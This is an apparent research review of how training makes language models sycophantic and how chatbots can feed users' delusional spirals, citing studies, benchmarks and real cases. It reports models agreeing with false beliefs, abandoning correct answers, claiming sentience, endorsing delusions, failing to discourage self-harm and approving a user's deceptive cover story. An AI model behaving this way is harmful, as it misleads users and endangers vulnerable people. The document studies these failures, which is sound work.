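Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the model agrees in 20% of its answers and corrects the user in 80%. Agreeing earns a reward that is 1 higher than correcting, and β is 1. Since exp(1) is about 2.72, the weight of the agreeing answers rises to 0.20 × 2.72 = 0.54, while the weight of the corrections stays at 0.80. The share of answers that agree therefore rises from 20% to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.80), or about 40%.

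A lead of 1 is large. In the usual statistical model of ratings, it means that people choose the agreeable answer 73% of the time. The HH-RLHF figures suggest a lead of only about 0.35, since the preferred answer was the more validating one in about 59% of pairs, leaving out ties. That lead would raise the share of agreeable answers from 20% to only 26% with β at 1, but to 90% with β at 0.1. This calculation is rough, because those pairs include many in which the user was right and real training never reaches the exact solution, but it explains how a developer could make a model strongly agreeable even if people only slightly prefer agreeable answers.

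Flattery can also decrease under the formula. If raters prefer corrections and agreeable answers score 1 lower than corrections, the share of agreeable answers falls from 20% to about 8%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training increases agreement with false beliefs exactly when agreement correlates with high exponential reward among the answers the model already gives. The size of the increase also depends on how often the model agrees before training. Under the conditions of the first example, a model that starts at 1% would rise only to 2.7%, because there is so little agreement to multiply.

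For gentle training, the condition simplifies to whether agreeable answers receive a higher reward on average. Shapira and colleagues trace that average to the raters. If the ratings fit the statistical form built into the reward model, agreement receives a higher average reward exactly when raters lean toward it in direct comparisons with corrections. The lean is measured in log-odds, so stronger preferences count for more. Raters could prefer agreement in most pairs and still produce a reward that favors correction, if they overwhelmingly preferred a few corrections. If the ratings fit that form poorly, the lean has to be large enough to outweigh the error.

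These proofs assume unlimited rating data and training that reaches the exact optimum. Under strong training, a few agreeable answers with extreme rewards can produce the opposite of what the averages predict.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement. For each of many factual questions in which the user leaned toward a mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the team had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. The reward models therefore favored correction on most questions, but users would still encounter the exceptions often.

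The paper also derives the smallest change that would stop the increase, a penalty on agreement with false beliefs that exactly cancels the extra reward it receives. In the example above, subtracting 1 from the reward of agreeable answers returns their share to 20%. The share would not fall further, because the penalty only stops preference training from adding sycophancy and does not remove any the model already had.

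Profit plays no part in the mathematics, which is the same for a company, a charity or a hobbyist. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because they may reward a model for sharing their misconceptions. The high figure for mistaken moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where voters judge answers to their own prompts, fits this conjecture, although the datasets differ in many other ways. If the conjecture is right, a hobbyist who trained a home model only on their own ratings would run a particular risk of making it sycophantic.

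### Testing each stage of training

The formula takes the old probability as given, so it cannot explain why the model already agreed 20% of the time. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin by testing three models whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 come from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, and SmolLM3 comes from the company Hugging Face. Tülu 3 is built on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pre-training data are not public.

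The team used three benchmarks. In the first, a user disputes a correct answer to a math or medical question and argues for a wrong one. In the second, a user describes their background and opinions and then asks for the model's opinion. The third measures how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing when responding to requests for personal advice and statements with questionable assumptions. The table gives the results in percent, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

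| Test | Model | Base model (pre-training only) | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed facts | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
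| Personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After instruction tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increases were in the advice test and came a stage earlier, during instruction tuning. If ratings were the main source of sycophancy, the largest increases should have come during preference training.

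The 92% somewhat overstates the case, because not every test has a baseline of zero. On the opinion test, a model that ignored the user's views would score 50%. Tülu 3 already had about 83% of its final points above that baseline before preference training began.

The advice scores also count some replies that a reasonable friend might give, such as acknowledging that someone is upset. But such replies can't easily explain the large gap between the model and people. People answering the same open-ended questions validated the asker's feelings in 19.3% of their replies, while the final OLMo 3 did so in 88.7%.

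OLMo 3's developers finished training it with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. This stage used no human ratings, but it raised the model's agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points, one of the biggest increases late in training. Yang and colleagues don't establish why.

They also tried to find which training data was responsible. They identified a pattern of activity inside each model that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, and measured how strongly samples of the training data activated it. Examples for instruction tuning and preference training scored about the same on average, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many instruction-tuning examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from instruction tuning.

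This part of the study is less convincing. The highest-scoring dataset for OLMo 3 consists of grade-school math problems about invented people, including a skeptical beef farmer named Mr. Johnson, which seem unlikely to teach a model much about flattery. The pattern may track tone or the presence of named characters. When the team artificially strengthened the pattern in OLMo 3 at the layer used to score the data, judged sycophancy rose by only 0.8 points out of 100, well within the noise. Counting examples also treats them all as equally influential. In all three models' preference data, the preferred answers activated the pattern slightly more than the rejected ones.

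### Two behaviors with one name

Earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions about which stage of training makes models sycophantic. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that large models agreed with users' stated opinions after pre-training alone. A later rerun of one of their tests on OpenAI's base models found little or no such agreement. Other teams traced sycophancy to instruction tuning or preference training.

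Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that many of these studies measured different things. They tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions and distinguished a claim in the prompt ("I think the answer is B") from an objection made after the model has answered.

They also separated how far a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 60% and option B 20%, odds of 3 to 1. The user suggests B, and the probabilities become 30% and 40%, odds of 3 to 4. The suggestion has cut the odds by a factor of four and changed the answer. If another model starts at 90% and 1%, odds of 90 to 1, the same factor of four leaves the odds at 22.5 to 1 and the answer unchanged. Counting only changed answers would make the second model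 look resistant, although the suggestion moved it just as much.

Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt. These models already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong, and in 196 of 200 comparisons between sources or wordings, the finished model ranked the two in the same order as its base model. Merely mentioning that B was one of the options produced between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement, so part of the effect isn't deference to a person. Text prediction alone may explain this, since a statement about an answer often helps predict what comes next in a document.

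When the user objected only that an answer seemed wrong, however, the base models mostly kept it. Every later version gave up correct answers more often than its base did, even when Yao and colleagues compared answers in which the models had been equally confident. The finished models gave way more than half the time on their least certain answers.

The models did worse when the user named an alternative. When the user suggested a wrong option before the model had answered, the trained models adopted it on 12 to 52% of the questions they would otherwise have got right. When the user said the same sentence after the model had answered, they adopted it on 61 to 100%. Several models gave in almost as often when they had been certain of their answer as when they had not. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would defend a confident answer better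 than an uncertain one.

The studies conflict largely because they measured different behaviors. Perez and colleagues measured agreement with views in the prompt and found it in base models, while studies of repeated objections found a behavior that later training adds. Later training also makes models roughly 2 to 20 times firmer, so they can change fewer answers even when users influence them just as much.

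It also helps explain why the base models in the table above do worst on disputed facts. Yang and colleagues put half of their rebuttals before the question, and every rebuttal named a wrong answer. Their score therefore mixes the two behaviors and leaves out objections that name no answer, which base models handle best.

Yao and colleagues read only the first letter of each answer and tested two-turn exchanges, mostly with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One base model stopped answering in the required form once the user objected, so the finding about base models in conversation comes from the other three. Their results also disagree with an earlier study, in which smaller base models abandoned their answers about half the time when simply challenged.

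### Preference training without human raters

Yao and colleagues found that preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to give way to an objection but made an older OLMo model more likely to do so. The same nonprofit developed both models, so their training recipes must have differed.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found one such ingredient in OLMo 3. They asked the model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected in 11 ways. It abandoned its answer 12% of the time after instruction tuning and 32% after preference training. That is a much larger jump than Yang and colleagues saw at the same stage, so their averages don't show that preference training is harmless.

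OLMo 3 learned to give way to objections without any human rater asking for it. For about half of the preference data, the developers had a large model, Qwen3-32B, write the preferred answers and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, write the rejected ones, because they expected the larger model's answers to be better usually. GPT-4.1 judged most of the rest. Qwen3-32B gave way to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training on the contrast between their answers taught OLMo 3 whatever distinguished the two models, which included this tendency as well as better answers.

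When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels so that the tiny model's answers counted as preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. They also applied the large-and-tiny recipe to Tülu 3, which more than doubled its rate, whereas the model's original preference training had slightly lowered it.

Screening the data for flattery would not have caught the problem. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model accepting a false claim. The preferred answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples barely helped. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) examined the same data with other tools and couldn't locate the source either.

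A developer with good intentions can also introduce flattery. When an AI model judges answers during training, someone has to tell it what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with AI judges told to emphasize values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the judges played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Still, a charity might well want a chatbot for lonely people to be empathetic and supportive.

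### Flattery from a nonprofit

OLMo and Tülu are the clearest evidence that a developer can produce a sycophantic model without a profit motive. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI builds them for research and releases them for free, but the final versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 both sided with the user on 93.5% of opinion questions. SmolLM3, which a company built, scored 91.7%. It is also smaller and was trained differently, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of ownership, but there is no sign that the nonprofit's models flatter less.

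The type of owner doesn't predict how often a model abandons its firmest answers when a user names a wrong alternative. Llama 3.1 allows a closer comparison, because Meta and the nonprofit Allen Institute both trained chat models from the same base. Meta's version abandoned nearly all of its firmest answers, while the institute's Tülu versions abandoned between a third and three quarters. But the institute's OLMo 2 abandoned all of them. Qwen2.5, by the Chinese company Alibaba, had the best result among the finished models, abandoning about a quarter.

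A defender of the profit explanation can reasonably reply that the nonprofit may have copied its flattery from companies. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that commercial models, themselves preference-trained, wrote a sizable part of the instruction data for the models they tested. The published recipes support this. The data for both Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 include many synthetic exercises and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In OLMo 3's preference data, commercial developers' models wrote or judged most of the answers. Flattery that a company trained into its chatbot could pass through the chatbot's answers into a nonprofit's data, and from there into a model on a home computer.

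The data in the recipes fits the objection only loosely. On Yang and colleagues' measure of sycophancy, the human-written sets OpenAssistant and No Robots scored below the Tülu 3 average. One set of synthetic math problems scored highest, but another scored nearly as low as OpenAssistant, and the ChatGPT conversations were close to the average. Given the doubts about what the measure tracks, these scores can't settle whether the objection is right.

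Copying from commercial chatbots is also unlikely to explain all of the flattery. Perez and colleagues found that base models agreed with users in 2022, when chatbots had written very little of the web. Copying more easily explains why models give way to objections, since that habit appears after pre-training, when developers start to use other models' answers. None of the studies here tests this directly by training the same base model once on only human-written instructions and answers and once on synthetic ones, then comparing how often each version gives way.

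Even if the inheritance is real, it would not prove that the companies' flattery came from a desire for profit, since it could have come from the same ratings and data choices one step earlier. The evidence rules out the simple claim that a model flatters its users because its own developer earns money when they stay. A company that wants engagement can still make flattery worse, as the reward systems of Chai and others show.

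Yang and colleagues, by contrast, argue that blaming preference training amounts to blaming users, as though they had asked for flattery. If most of the flattery comes from pre-training and instruction tuning, developers bear more of the responsibility, because they choose the data for those stages. They add that developers tend to benefit when sycophancy increases engagement, while users bear most of the risk.

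The first half of this argument is well supported. Human ratings favor flattery only weakly. In a sample of Reddit replies that Yang and colleagues checked, the reply readers preferred scored higher for sycophancy in only 52 to 53% of pairs. Blank and colleagues' result also supports the argument. Although it concerns preference training, the harmful choice was which two models the developers compared. The remark about engagement is weaker evidence here because it is about who gains from sycophancy, and the Allen Institute chose similar data without that gain. Cost and convenience are enough to explain why a developer would use answers from a stronger model instead of paying people to write them.

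### What a home user can change

Downloaded models have this sycophancy too, but home users can do something about it. Going back to the base model would avoid the tendency to give in when a user objects without giving a reason, but the base model would hardly be usable as a companion. In Yang and colleagues' advice test, only 15 to 48% of the base models' replies were coherent and addressed the user's situation.

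Choosing another model is more practical, since the differences between recipes are large. Users who have the model's files can also attempt a repair that ChatGPT customers cannot. While the models were running, Yang and colleagues weakened the internal pattern they had linked to agreement. Sycophancy ratings fell by 5 to 11 points out of 100, with little loss of coherence. However, they tested only 20 prompts, and the drop was clearly larger than the noise only for OLMo 3. The repair also takes more skill than most users of companion chatbots have.

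Users can just as easily make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed a person's character also increased it, even when that person wasn't the user. Long, neutral analytical text slightly reduced it. Commercial services can add such profiles through their memory features. People who build a companion at home often write the profile themselves because they want its replies to be personal.

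## Can a conversation feed a delusion when nobody intends it?

Flattery from a chatbot becomes more dangerous when the user bases further ideas on it and the model keeps agreeing for weeks. A single flattering reply rarely does much harm. In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed that he was living in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

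*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) treats his case as an example of a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which a user grows ever more confident in a false belief because the replies keep supporting it. Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model in which spirals occur without a gullible user or a manipulative product, the causes many people would blame.

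### A spiral in four steps

The model has one user, one bot and one question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In truth they are safe. The conversation runs in rounds of four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. She chooses it in proportion to her belief, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70% of rounds.
2. The bot draws two facts that bear on the question, like headlines from the day's news. Some facts point the wrong way, since a child can have a severe allergic reaction even to a vaccine that is safe overall.
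3. The bot picks something to report. In an impartial round it chooses one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. In a sycophantic round it makes whichever claim will most raise the user's confidence in the opinion she has just voiced, whether or not the claim is true.
4. The user revises her belief in light of the claim, and the next round begins.

In each round, the bot is sycophantic with probability π, called the sycophancy rate, and impartial otherwise. A catastrophic spiral occurs when the user becomes at least 99% confident of the false answer within 100 rounds.

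The bot only validates each message. It has no information about which answer is true and isn't designed to move the user toward either one. If she says tomorrow that vaccines are safe, a sycophantic reply will support that too.

The user in the model reasons better than any real person because she follows Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to revise a belief given new evidence. In the first version of the model, her only mistake is to assume that the bot is impartial.

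### How twelve replies produce near-certainty

In the simulations, each fact points toward the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5. If vaccines really were dangerous, the two probabilities would be swapped. A fact that suggests danger is therefore (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5 times as likely in a world where vaccines are dangerous as in one where they are safe. For a user who trusts the bot, this gives a simple rule:

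**New odds of the false belief = old odds × 1.5 after a reply that supports it, or ÷ 1.5 after a reply that contradicts it**

The user starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1. One supporting reply raises her confidence to 60%, and five raise it to 88%. After eleven the odds are 86.5 to 1, or 98.9%, and the twelfth brings them to about 130 to 1, or 99.2%, which is over the threshold. Only the net count matters, so 30 supporting and 18 contradicting replies have the same effect as 12 supporting replies alone.

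An impartial bot would rarely produce that lead, because three in five of its replies point to the truth. The chance that its misleading replies ever get 12 ahead is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%.

Sycophancy raises the chance of delusion because each reply depends on what the user has said, and what she says depends on earlier replies. When π = 0.5 and she is undecided, 45% of replies are misleading, so on average she still moves toward the truth. But two misleading replies in a row raise her confidence in the false opinion to 69%. She then voices that opinion more often and the bot supports it more often, so about 55% of the replies she gets are misleading. From there she tends to move further from the truth, although the bot still chooses its replies in the same way.

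Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 they occurred in half of all conversations. The bot's replies then carry no information about the world, and the user becomes sure of one answer or the other depending on which opinions she happened to voice first.

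For comparison, the team simulated a bot that made random claims regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused spirals, but fewer at every rate above zero. This difference is the paper's best evidence that the feedback loop does damage beyond the false claims themselves.

### Truthful bots and wary users

Preventing the bot from lying reduces the problem but doesn't end it. Chandra and colleagues tested a "factual" sycophant, which draws two true facts and reports the one more agreeable to the user. When the user voices the false opinion, at least one of the two facts supports it 64% of the time, since 1 − (3/5)² = 0.64. An impartial bot would report a misleading fact only 40% of the time. Spirals were rarer than with a bot that could invent evidence, but they still increased with π, and the increase was significant from π = 0.1 upward. A home user who connects a model to a library of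 reliable documents is therefore only partly protected, because the model can still choose what to report from them.

The team then modelled an "informed" user who knows how the bot works but not how often it flatters (π). She estimates π from its replies, along with the truth about vaccines. Spirals became much rarer, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5 they were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot. At higher rates they declined again, because constant flattery is easy to detect and she learns to ignore it. A bot that flatters half the time is more dangerous to her than one that always does, since she has good reason to believe some of what it reports.

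Even with an informed user and a factual bot, the rate of spirals remained significantly above the baseline at π = 0.2 and above. The factual bot misled the informed user more effectively than the lying bot did. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selected truths are harder to detect statistically than made-up claims.

People who host their own companions often resemble the informed user. Someone who has written "be warm and supportive" into a character's instructions almost certainly knows that it flatters her. In the model, this knowledge considerably reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Real people may do worse than the model's informed user. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but they continued to spiral into delusion.

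### What the model assumes

Chandra and colleagues give the usual explanation for sycophancy, training on human feedback, but their model takes sycophancy as given. None of the model's four steps involves an owner or a subscription, so a chatbot on a home computer with the same π would produce the same spirals.

The value of π in practice is harder to determine. The paper takes an estimate of 50 to 70% from SycEval, a test using mathematical and medical questions. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) cites a much lower figure from the same test, 14.66%, for how often models gave up a correct answer for the user's wrong one. The higher estimate presumably also counts models that gave way to a user who was right. Neither figure quite measures π, which is how often a model selects evidence to please the user.

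The model also makes spirals more likely by assuming a starting belief of 50%. Few people think there is a 50% chance that they live in a simulation. A user who gives that idea 1 chance in 1,000 needs 29 net confirmations to reach 99%. She would also voice it in only 1 message in 1,000, so the bot would rarely get to support it. Chandra and colleagues note that a stronger initial belief in the truth makes spirals rarer. The model therefore explains how an existing suspicion becomes a conviction better than it explains how the suspicion arises.

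Finally, π stays constant for all 100 rounds. Real models change as a conversation grows.

### How a long conversation changes the replies

A model's context window limits how much of a conversation it can take into account. The first version of ChatGPT could hold about 3,000 words, while some current models can hold hundreds of times as much. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) argue that AI-related delusions could not have taken their present form without this growth, because earlier chatbots lost track of the conversation after a few exchanges.

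To test the effect on five commercial models, researchers used a 116-turn conversation between GPT-5 and "Lee", a depressed and isolated man played by a member of the team. During the conversation, Lee becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation. The chatbot takes the name Anima, claims to be becoming conscious and helps Lee keep a log of evidence. Each model then answered a set of worrying messages from Lee after being given none of this conversation, the first 50 turns, or all of it.

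GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave riskier answers, which tended to get worse as the conversation history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant gave safer answers and intervened more strongly when they had more of the history. They often acknowledged earlier mistakes in the conversation so that Lee would not feel betrayed by the change of course. A long delusional conversation therefore does not have to lead a model to go along with the delusion. Whether it does depends on the model's training, which a home user gets with the model file.

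Better models are still susceptible, however. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm. When the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages to the history raised the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Longer histories could have this effect because they contain more bad replies for the model to imitate. When the team controlled for that, 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusion-related behavior by about 4 percentage points and the rate of relationship-related behavior, such as declaring romantic affection, by about 6.

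A home user can clear the chat history or limit how much of it the model receives, which should weaken the pull toward delusion. But some of the companion builders Feng and colleagues interviewed had instead added memory files. People want a companion that remembers them, and the same memory preserves a shared delusion from one day to the next.

### How open-weight models respond to delusions

The best-known early comparison is Spiral-Bench, which the researcher Sam Paech published in August 2025. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, plays a trusting "seeker" who pursues conspiracy theories or wild ideas in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-5 then grades the tested model's replies for behaviors such as pushback, escalation and delusion reinforcement.

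The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reported the first results. On a scale where higher is safer, the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, which run only on company servers, scored above 86. But gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, was among the more resistant models, which weakens the case against home use. The Decoder described it as "the cold shower" for its sober replies. These scores are out of date, since several generations of models have appeared after them.

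Rankings of this kind also depend on who plays the user. In *AI Induced Psychosis*, Hua (2025) found that Claude 4 Sonnet did well with his own simulated patients, although it had done poorly on Spiral-Bench. He concluded that the model was susceptible specifically to the seeker, Spiral-Bench's simulated user.

Two studies from August 2026 add evidence. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month. The imaginary user is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and becomes more and more suspicious of technology, including the AI he is talking to. Four trained psychology students rated whether each reply recognized that something was clinically wrong.

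DeepSeek-V3, the only open-weight model in the group, never revised its interpretation of the user's situation, and it mentioned professional help only once, on day 3. Three commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, failed in the same way. As the user deteriorated, all four offered more emotional support and less factual explanation. Identifying the problem did not guarantee protection either, because GPT-5.1 Instant eventually described it in clinical terms but never advised the user to step away from the chat.

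Comparing two versions from one company is more informative than comparing open and closed models. Claude Sonnet 4 never recognized the problem, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized it on day 6 and recommended a break from the chatbot on day 7. Anthropic sold access to both, so the difference more likely comes from a change in training than from a change in the company's motives. But each model had only one conversation, and the script did not adapt to its replies, so small differences in timing mean little.

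Moore and colleagues tested two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba on the real conversations. From extracts of up to 20 messages, they showed the model everything up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. GPT-5.1 then labeled whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion. Its labels matched those of human raters in about 78% of cases.

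Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, showed delusion-related behavior at a rate of 12.8%, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and 86.2% in the original chats. But when users talked about hurting themselves or others, it discouraged harm only 5.0% of the time, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. The small model would therefore do little to encourage a home user's delusion, but it would hardly ever discourage the user from acting on it, and no company would be watching for a crisis.

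The much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B flattered users and supported their delusions more than the small model did. In its visible reasoning, it often justified a risky reply by classing the conversation as role-play or creative writing, which suggests one cause. In one exchange about AI sentience, it reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story it was "alive" through the user's love. Self-hosted companions usually run as characters in a story, so a model that relaxes its standards for fiction may do so in every conversation it has as a companion.

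In this test the Qwen models were also continuing conversations that other chatbots had led, mostly GPT-4o. A person talking to Qwen from the start might never have reached the same point.

*AI Psychosis* (2026) reports simulations with GPT-5 and small Qwen and Llama models in which the drift toward delusion-related language weakened substantially when the model took account of a running score of how delusional the user's language had become. This suggests that such a score could help on small models too. A technically skilled user could add one at home, but someone already in a delusional spiral is unlikely to install it, so it would have to be in place beforehand.

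### The same model behind two interfaces

Nearly all of these tests send messages to a model through its API, as programmers do. Ordinary users type into an app, where the deployer may add its own instructions, filters and memory. To check whether this matters, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 14 of the Spiral-Bench scenarios on GPT-4o and GPT-5, once through the ChatGPT website and once through the API versions that OpenAI provides for studying how ChatGPT behaves. Research assistants copied the simulated user's messages into the website by hand and graded all 56 conversations.

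GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as on the website, and the website version referred users to outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the website version did slightly worse. Something between the model and the user changes the replies, but it does not always make them safer.

Results also changed over time. The API version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as protective behavior when Paech tested it in August 2025. When Kirgis and colleagues tested it in October, protective behavior outweighed harmful behavior by a similar margin. The August result is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's score of over 86 on the same benchmark that month, unless "GPT-5" referred to models that behaved quite differently.

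The audit's sample is small and both halves concern a company's service, so it is only indirect evidence about local use. A benchmark usually tests an open-weight model at full size, with neutral instructions and a short conversation. At home the same model may run in compressed form, inside a program such as SillyTavern, playing a character written to be devoted, with months of chat history. Each of these differences could change its replies as much as ChatGPT's interface does, and the GPT-5 result suggests that nobody can safely assume in which direction. No comparable audit of home installations appears to exist.

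Local models do have an advantage for testing, because a downloaded file stays the same until the user replaces it. A result for a particular file with particular settings will still apply next year, whereas Kirgis and colleagues could not count on their results holding for two months.

### Cases among real users

The people in documented cases overwhelmingly used commercial chatbots. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 cases collected by the Human Line Project, a support organization, and at least 14 deaths that journalists have linked to serious delusional spirals. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), the fullest published record of such conversations, covers 391,562 messages in the chats of 19 people who reported harm. Users showed signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of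 its own. In the chats from this collection that Moore and colleagues later used, GPT-4o wrote 89.5% of the chatbot's messages and GPT-5 wrote the rest.

Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases, including suicides and psychosis. ChatGPT featured in 71.8% of the articles and Character.AI in 14.1%, partly because the researchers searched for "ChatGPT" and "Character AI" by name, and for general phrases such as "AI chatbot", but not for any model that people run at home.

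Journalists don't choose which cases appear in hospital records, but the records still have gaps. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose psychosis had apparently worsened through chatbot use. Clinicians had recorded ChatGPT in 15 of these cases, but the published figures do not show which chatbot was involved in the other 13.

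There seems to be no published case of a delusional spiral with a self-hosted model. The Californian broadcaster KION reported the nearest case, that of a man named James who came to believe that an AI was conscious and set out to build it a home on a computer in his basement. But it was ChatGPT, not a self-hosted model, that encouraged him, supplied the code and approved his cover story, which was to tell his wife that he was making something like Amazon's Alexa. He later said that what he built was "very slightly cool" and nothing like the conscious companion he had imagined. He wanted user control because of the delusion, so his case is not evidence that a model under user control can cause one.

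The absence of cases involving local models proves little, because so few people run their own models. In the Reddit community described earlier, local or open-source models made up 1.3% of companions. If that share held among all chatbot users and local models were exactly as dangerous as commercial ones, a collection of 36 cases would include, on average, about half a case involving a local model, and the chance of finding none would be 62%. The true share is probably smaller, which would make finding none even more likely.

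Cases are also less likely to become known when the chatbot runs on the user's own computer. OpenAI could estimate that 0.07% of its weekly users, about 560,000 people at the time, show possible signs of psychosis or mania because their conversations pass through its servers. Nobody can produce such a figure for people who chat on their own machines. Lawsuits have brought many of the commercial cases to public attention, but when users run the chatbot themselves, there is no company running it for a family to sue.

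The same gaps prevent anyone from concluding that local models are more dangerous. The best available inference, based on the mechanism and the tests above, is that some open-weight models could reinforce a real person's delusions. They do so in tests, and running them on a home computer would not prevent it.

### Mutual reinforcement or prior vulnerability?

Psychiatrists disagree about how much of a delusion comes from the conversation and how much from the person. Au Yeung and colleagues emphasize the conversation, arguing that a social media feed mostly influences its reader in one direction, whereas a chatbot's replies shape the user's beliefs and the user's messages shape the next replies. They call the result an "echo chamber of one". The nearest established diagnosis is folie à deux, a delusion that two people share. Nicholls and colleagues describe the process similarly, as two sides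 adapting to each other until they reach a view that neither began with.

This account could explain why most patients in the reported cases have delusions, often grandiose, without the hallucinations or disordered speech that frequently accompany psychosis. If chatbots act mainly by supporting beliefs, delusions are the symptom we would expect.

Other accounts start from the patient. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a psychiatric review from June 2026, describes an interaction among person, platform and context. It notes that people may use a chatbot more because they are already unwell, and that this use then makes them worse. Lack of sleep and isolation are known risks for psychosis. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that a chatbot available at every hour can contribute to both, and a chatbot on a home computer is also available at every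 hour.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose case shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. Drug use had set off his mania. The chatbot then appeared to confirm his delusions and contradicted medical advice, which may well have made the episode harder to treat.

The Vanderbilt records partly support both sides. For 17 of the 28 patients, this was their first psychotic episode, a far higher share than among patients whose chatbot use had been harmless, which might suggest that chatbots make healthy people ill. But 24 had received outpatient treatment before, and 25 had taken psychiatric medication. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3. They classified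 no case as a delusion that patient and chatbot had written together, but clinical notes rarely include the chats that would reveal this. All the patients had sought psychiatric care, so the study cannot show how often a healthy user becomes ill.

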